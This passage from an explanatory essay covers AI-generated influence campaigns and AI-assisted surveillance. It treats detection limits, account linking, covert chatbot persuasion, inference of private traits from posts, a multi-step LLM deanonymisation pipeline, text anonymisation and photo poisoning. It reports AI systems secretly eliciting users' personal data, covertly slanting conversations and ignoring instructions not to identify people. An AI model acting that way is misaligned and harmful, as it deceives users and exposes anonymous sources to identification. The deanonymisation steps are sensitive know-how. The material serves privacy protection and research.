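A platform might instead try to recognise the attacker's messages and remove them. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do this by looking at a text. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The limit is

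AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much machine text differs from human text. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875, if TV is 0.5, but only 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, if TV is 0.1, which is little better than guessing.

The limit follows from the definition of TV. For any detector, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If the platform accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of human texts, it can catch at most 51 per cent of machine texts when TV is 0.5, and 11 per cent when TV is 0.1. In a forum with 10,000 comments, 500 of them written by a machine, a platform facing a TV of 0.1 would catch no more than 55 machine comments and wrongly flag about 95 human ones.

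A stronger attacking model can imitate people more closely, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between its output and theirs. The defender can't make up for that with a better detecting model, because the limit that TV sets on detection applies to every detector. The attacker's model therefore matters a great deal here, and upgrading the defender's may achieve nothing.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a defender often has many texts from the same source. Unless machine text is identical to human text, small differences add up until detection becomes almost certain. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 55 per cent of machine posts and 45 per cent of human ones, and that posts are independent. One post barely helps to tell human from machine. Given 100 posts from each of two accounts, one human and one machine,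 guessing that the account with the habit in more posts is the machine would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Given 500 posts from one account, a platform that classed it as a machine if more than 250 showed the habit would misjudge about 1 per cent of accounts of either kind.

The number of posts needed to detect AI writing grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. If a better model halves that distance, the defender needs about four times as many posts. The attacker can also use 500 accounts that post once each, so the defender has to work out which accounts belong together before it can combine the evidence. And many honest people now write with the help of AI, so showing that a machine wrote a post doesn't prove that the post is part of a hostile campaign.

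### Watching accounts instead of words

A platform can connect the accounts by looking at when they were created, which devices and networks they use, whom they contact, and whether they keep sharing the same links at the same moment. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 per cent chance of sharing a given link within the same minute. If each link is independent, the chance that they do so for five links in a row is one in ten billion. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so around 50 innocent pairs would still match by chance. Requiring eight links in a row would reduce that to practically none. Real people act less independently than this, since fans of one football club may all share a goal within seconds, so somebody should check the matches before the platform removes anyone.

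Better writing doesn't hide these traces. A stronger model could vary the timing and give each account its own interests, but the attacker would still need phone numbers, devices and accounts with a believable past. Such a campaign costs more and spreads more slowly, which may be enough for the defence to hold. The platform also needs to act quickly, because in the simulations described earlier, removing AI accounts undid their effect only if it happened early.

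The model's developer can also stop a campaign, but only if the attacker rents the model. A political party has neither the platform's records nor the developer's, so it depends on both companies being willing to help.

### Reach against skill

An invented example shows how skill and reach trade off. An attacker with a frontier model moves opinion by 12 points among the 10 per cent of voters it reaches. A defender with a trailing model moves opinion 9 points the other way among 20 per cent of voters. If the effects add, the attacker shifts average opinion by 1.2 points and the defender shifts it back by 1.8.

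| Case | Attacker's shift | Defender's shift | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender reaches twice as many people | 12 × 10% = 1.2 | 9 × 20% = 1.8 | Defender gains 0.6 |
| The same, with equal models | 12 × 10% = 1.2 | 12 × 20% = 2.4 | Defender gains 1.2 |
| The attacker owns the channels | 12 × 30% = 3.6 | 9 × 5% = 0.45 | Attacker gains 3.15 |
| The same, with equal models | 12 × 30% = 3.6 | 12 × 5% = 0.6 | Attacker gains 3.0 |

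In the first case, the attacker would have to move each person by more than 18 points to come out ahead. The attacker does come out ahead when it owns the channels, because it can reach more people and keep most of them from seeing the defender's replies. Giving the defender a frontier model would then recover only 0.15 points. Because its audience is small, the defender would have to move each person it reaches by 72 points to break even, far more than any experiment has found.

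An average over all voters doesn't show whether the same people heard both messages. If the defender can only correct a false claim, its message does nothing for people who never heard the claim. If it reaches 20 per cent of voters at random, only a tenth of them will have heard the attacker, so it removes just 0.18 of the attacker's 1.2 points. If it could reach only the 10 per cent who heard the claim, it would remove 0.9 points with half as many messages. Only the platform itself can send a correction to everyone who saw a post.

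But owning a channel doesn't guarantee a full conversation. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments into ordinary use, it had only about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. At that rate, the owner in the example would gain 0.36 points from its 30 per cent, slightly less than the defender's 0.45. An owner does better if it can also set the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and a favourable slant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away.

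The difficulty of reaching people may also explain why large effects in experiments haven't led to obvious effects outside them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, we should see it working by now, and finds no evidence that it is. Simon (2026) likewise thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that it may be harder to turn the ability to persuade into real influence than to have that ability. Covert campaigns are hard to measure, so the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence that they fail.

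If Orchinik and Rand's result held outside the laboratory, showing every user a warning would roughly halve the attacker's 12 points, but a platform's owner is unlikely to warn people about its own campaign. A party that fears such an owner should build ways to reach voters that the owner can't cut off, such as its own phone list, local radio and volunteers who knock on doors. It has to do this long before the vote, because a better model won't give it an audience in the final week.

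## Hiding from an observer with stronger AI

Anything a whistleblower or an anonymous writer publishes gives an observer something to study. AI can help the observer read everything it has collected, infer private facts from ordinary text, work out which accounts belong to the same person, and recognise faces and places in photos.

### Collection and analysis

To collect data, an observer needs access, such as a camera in the street, a copy of an online forum or a phone company's records. Analysing the data takes people or models. A stronger model improves only the analysis, so even an observer with the best model learns nothing from a conversation that nobody recorded. A phone company with a mediocre model can learn a great deal about millions of customers because it has their records.

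Slow analysis used to protect people, because an agency could record far more than its staff could read. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues spent about 112 hours inferring personal facts about 520 Reddit users from their comments. They estimate that a language model does the same work 240 times faster, in less than half an hour, at a hundredth of the cost.

### Private facts in ordinary text

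The researchers noted each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status where the comments revealed them. For this, the researchers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. They then had nine models infer the same facts from the comments alone. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", which GPT-4 identifies as a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne.

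GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the facts. The open-weight Llama-2 70B got 66 per cent right, and the much smaller Llama-2 7B got 51 per cent. An observer using Llama-2 7B would still have found 60 per cent as many facts as one using GPT-4.

Masking names and places gave limited protection. After a commercial Microsoft tool removed every location it recognised, GPT-4 could still infer where 55 per cent of the users lived, down from 86 per cent. Across the traits the tool covered, masking reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 41 percentage points when the clues were most obvious, but by only 8 when they were subtlest, such as local slang.

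A chatbot can also collect new clues by steering a conversation. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, a friendly chatbot secretly tried to learn each user's age, sex and home location. It inferred 59 per cent of these facts correctly. AI models played the users, so real people might reveal more or less.

### Linking an account to a name

A few inferred facts can identify someone when combined. Many women are 47, but a small town may have only one 47-year-old woman who teaches chemistry. Deanonymisation means working out who wrote something from data that doesn't include their name.

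Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated it in four steps:

1. A model summarises what each person's posts reveal about them.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the known profiles most similar to the target's.
3. A model compares the best candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
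4. The system discards any match in which the model has too little confidence.

The researchers tested this on 987 people who had both a LinkedIn profile and an account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, mixed them with about 88,000 others, and asked the system to find each person's account. The table shows the share of people the system matched correctly (recall) when 90 per cent of its matches were right (precision). The researchers extrapolated the last two rows.

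| Accounts to choose from | First two steps only | With a model comparing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million | about 12% | about 45% |
| 100 million | 0% | about 27% |

Making the crowd 89 times larger reduced the full system's recall by only about a fifth. An older method that compares lists of cities, employers and schools found almost nobody at this precision.

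Longer reasoning by the checking model helped most when the observer could tolerate few mistakes. At 90 per cent precision, the system did about equally well whether the model reasoned briefly or at length. At 99 per cent precision, longer reasoning raised recall from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent. A stronger model may similarly be more useful to an observer who needs to be nearly certain than to one who only wants a list of suspects.

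These people had publicly linked their two accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably less careful than a whistleblower would be. The recall figures are therefore likely too high for people trying to hide.

Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models in *AgentDoxx*. They wrote 822 artificial interviews using public facts about real people, removed the direct identifiers, and had AI agents search the web to work out who each person was. The five best of the 15 setups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. On this task, an observer with an open-weight model does almost as well as one with the leading commercial models tested, though Wen and Li did not test Anthropic's models or any unreleased ones.

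Most people are harder to find than the 822, who had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4 per cent.

### Innocent people who match

Suppose an observer has a leaked document and writing samples from one million people, one of whom is the source. The observer's model matches the document to the source 90 per cent of the time. If it also wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of the others, the source is hidden among about 1,000 other people. With a model that wrongly matches only 0.001 per cent, the source is hidden among about 10 others.

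| People in the pool | False-match rate | Innocent people who match | Chance that a given match is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 10 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 69% |

In the last row, the observer knows that the document came from an office with 400 staff, which helps it more than a model that makes one-hundredth as many errors would. A newspaper can therefore protect a source better by hiding which office a document came from than by disguising the source's prose.

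A thousand innocent matches may not protect the source for long, because the observer can investigate each one. Lermen and colleagues used agents to search for people on the open web, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. If checking a suspect costs about the same, checking a thousand would cost at most $4,000. An observer who doesn't mind hurting innocent people could also question all ten people the better model leaves as suspects.

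False matches cause the observer more trouble when it scans many accounts and most of their owners are not in its database. The formula that Lermen and colleagues use for precision is

precision = p × T / (p × T + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of accounts whose owner is in the database. For those accounts, T is the chance of a correct match and W the chance of a match with the wrong person. F is the chance that the system names someone when the true owner isn't in the database. If an observer scans 10,000 accounts with p at 1 per cent, T at 45 per cent, W at 1 per cent and F at 0.5 per cent, it gets about 45 correct matches and 51 wrong ones.

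From a test on Reddit accounts, the researchers estimate that their method would still find 9 per cent of the owners at 90 per cent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. For that to be true, the method would have to wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts without a match, but the researchers had only 5,000 such accounts to test. If it wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would more likely than not make no mistakes on those 5,000, yet about 92 per cent of its matches in the estimated scenario would be wrong. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that an observer could pick out a few people from a whole platform.

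### Cleaning a text before publishing it

A writer can use AI to find and remove revealing details. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, have one model act as the observer and another as the editor:

1. The observer model guesses the author's traits and explains which clues it used.
2. The editor model rewrites the parts of the text that contain those clues.
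3. The observer model reads only the new version and guesses again.
4. The loop ends when the observer model can infer nothing more, or after a set number of rounds.

In one example, a school principal in Cape Town praises Belgian beer and uses "yebo", a Zulu word for yes. The observer model guesses South Africa. After the editor model changes the word to "indeed" and removes a remark about coastal winds, the observer guesses the United States.

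GPT-4 could infer 87 per cent of the facts from 426 real Reddit profiles. Five rounds of the loop with GPT-4 reduced that share to 42 per cent, while Microsoft's masking tool reduced it only to 66 per cent. The loop was best at removing precise details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city in about 1 per cent of cases but the right country in 46 per cent.

Using GPT-4 means sending the private text to an outside company. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) avoids this by training Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on the writer's own computer, to play both roles. The model learned from records of GPT-4o anonymizing texts from invented people. After three rounds of anonymizing by the small model, the share of traits that an older OpenAI model could infer fell from 62.5 to 26.3 per cent. On harder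 texts, in which the clues were spread through a whole story, the share fell only from 84.6 to 50.5 per cent.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a similar small model further by rewarding it for hiding traits while keeping the text readable. From the texts this model cleaned at its most private setting, the open-weight model GLM-5 could infer 19.5 per cent of the traits, compared with 36.5 per cent when Claude Haiku 4.5 did the cleaning. But the small model's texts also lost much more of the writers' meaning, scoring 0.42 out of 1 for preserving it, compared with 0.76 for Claude's. Kim and colleagues give an example of such a loss, where their model turned a remark about vending machines in apartment walls, which suggested Tokyo, into "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places".

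A weaker editing model may therefore be a smaller problem for the writer than having to give up content. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) supports this. It ran one cleaning method on four models, two open-weight and two closed, and between 34.5 and 37.9 per cent of the private facts in Reddit profiles still leaked. The closed GPT-5.2 did worst. However, Staab and colleagues found that, among models without special training, larger ones hid more for the same loss of content, so a writer limited to a small model is better off with one trained for this job.

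Writing style can also reveal who wrote a text. *I Am No One* (2026) tested software that changes a text's style but keeps its content. Even when the observer retrained its model on the rewritten texts, its score for identifying authors fell from 77 to 35 out of 100.

### Whether a cleaned text stays safe from a stronger model

A writer can test a text only against the models available to them. Staab and colleagues had several models look for private facts in texts that GPT-4 had cleaned. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, found clearly fewer than GPT-4 did. A writer who had checked the texts with only one of the weaker models would have thought them safer than they were.

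Training against a weak observer can also teach an editing model to disguise clues instead of deleting them. In one version, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised the editing model only when a small observer model guessed correctly. The editing model learned to reword a clue just enough to mislead that observer, but the stronger GLM-5 still recovered it. On the harder texts, GLM-5 inferred 43.0 per cent of the traits after this training, compared with 37.7 per cent when the training penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. Part of that difference may be because the first version changed the texts less.

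Wen and Li ran the most direct test. They asked weak and strong models to identify people from the same interviews, which had been edited to hide who was speaking. In one condition, a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, trained on records of how stronger models had attacked other interviews, marked revealing phrases for removal. In another, a model replaced true details with plausible false ones. The table shows how often each attacker named the right person. All the attackers could search the web. The percentages are much higher than for typical interviews because the test used 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person.

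| Attacker | Original | Names masked | Revealing phrases removed | False details added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, long reasoning | 84.6% | 68.5% | 35.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, long reasoning | 95.1% | 79.0% | 50.3% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 79.0% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 85.3% | 54.5% | 56.6% |

Text that is safe from a weak model is often not safe from a strong one. Removing the revealing phrases cut GPT-4.1 Mini's correct identifications by almost three quarters, but Kimi K3's by less than half. A writer who tested the cleaned interviews with GPT-4.1 Mini would have expected about one person in nine to be at risk, but Kimi K3 could identify more than half. False details didn't reliably mislead the strong models either. Several detected contradictions among the details, treated them as transcription errors,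 and still identified the right person.

Heavier cleaning has done better against newer attackers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used 53 of the real Anthropic interviews whose subjects an AI agent had already identified. A model with web access first looked for details that could identify each person. Then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5, a mid-sized open-weight model, masked the revealing passages, wrote several replacements and kept the one that leaked least. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash then tried to identify the people again.

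| Cleaning method | People identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Masking names | 26 to 40 |
| The loop from Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 |
| The new method, depending on version and attacker | 0 to 7 |

GPT-4.1 is older and weaker than GPT-5.1, so in most of these cases a defender with a weaker model held against a stronger attacker, but the defense lost about a quarter of the information a researcher would want from the interviews. Li and colleagues didn't test attackers as recent as Kimi K3, and they used different interviews from those in the table above, so their method might do worse against today's models.

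For now, a writer with a good open-weight model can probably test a text against an observer of similar skill, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash did as well as the best closed models that Wen and Li tried. But the writer can't test it against a model released five years from now. Deleting a fact is safest, because a future model can work out what a disguised fact was but can't recover information that is gone from the text and unavailable elsewhere.

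### Photos and texts that cannot be changed later

Some software protects photos by changing their pixels slightly before a person posts them. If a company trains a face recogniser on these photos, the recogniser should fail to recognise that person in an ordinary photo. Researchers call this poisoning the training data. It worked well against the models of the time. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), it lowered a recogniser's accuracy on the protected people to 8 per cent.

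*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this success gives a false sense of security. People alter a photo once, before an observer copies it, and the alteration has to fool every later recogniser. The observer can train a new model to resist the alteration or wait for better technology. The paper evaluates two programs that alter photos in this way, Fawkes and LowKey. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

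They also reject the idea of an arms race. The makers of Fawkes can release a better version, but it will protect only photos that people haven't yet posted. Suppose two new recognisers appear each year, and each has a 20 per cent chance of defeating the alteration in an old photo. The chance that at least one succeeds within five years is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. One success is enough, because the observer can keep using that recogniser on every photo it has stored.

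Text has the same weakness, as does encrypted traffic that someone records now to decrypt later. In 2023, Staab and colleagues analysed Reddit comments from a public archive, written between 2012 and early 2016. The commenters couldn't have checked their comments against GPT-4, which did not yet exist.

### Giving the observer less to study

Publishing less makes a person harder to identify, whether the observer's model is weak or strong. Lermen and colleagues split each of 9,781 Reddit users' posts into two halves, according to which film forums they appeared in, and tried to match the halves using the films discussed. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of users whose halves had only one film in common, and 48 per cent of those whose halves shared ten or more. A source who writes one short statement is therefore much safer than one who posts for years under the same name.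 Using a separate account for each subject also helps, as long as the accounts don't mention the same job, town or hobby.

Deleting data helps if it happens before the observer makes a copy. Removing an old web page also makes it harder for an AI agent to confirm a guess. But a model may have learned the page's contents in training. Wen and Li found that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash could name 15 to 28 per cent of the 822 people without searching the web. An observer may already have downloaded these models, and deleting a page doesn't remove what those copies learned from it.

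Platforms can limit how much any outsider copies. Lermen and colleagues suggest capping automated requests for user data, detecting programs that copy pages in bulk, and restricting large exports. An observer that copies only a tenth of a forum's accounts can identify at most about a tenth of the people on it from their posts, however good its model is. These limits do little to protect someone whose posts the observer is already reading.

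The law can forbid collecting data or require deleting it. If a phone company has to erase its location records after 30 days, a stronger model released next year will have no older records from that company to analyse. The European Union's data protection law covers any information about an "identifiable" person, so an interview that seems anonymous today may fall under the law once a model can identify the speaker. Legal limits work best against companies and agencies that courts can punish, and do little against criminals or a foreign intelligence service. A government may also exempt its own agencies.

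Safeguards in the models are less dependable. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate in the version with long reasoning fell from 95 per cent to zero, but Llama 4 Maverick mostly did not follow the instruction and did slightly better than without it. An observer who runs an open-weight model can leave the instruction out. Lermen and colleagues doubt that the developers of closed models could reliably detect such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

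Searches leave evidence that a weaker model could check. In 37 per cent of the cases where the models in Wen and Li's test withheld a name, they had found it during their search. Spotting a name in a search record is much easier than working out whose name to look for. A court could use a weaker model to check whether an agency had searched for people it had no permission to investigate, provided the law gave the court access to complete records. A better model won't help the court if the agency can run searches without recording them.
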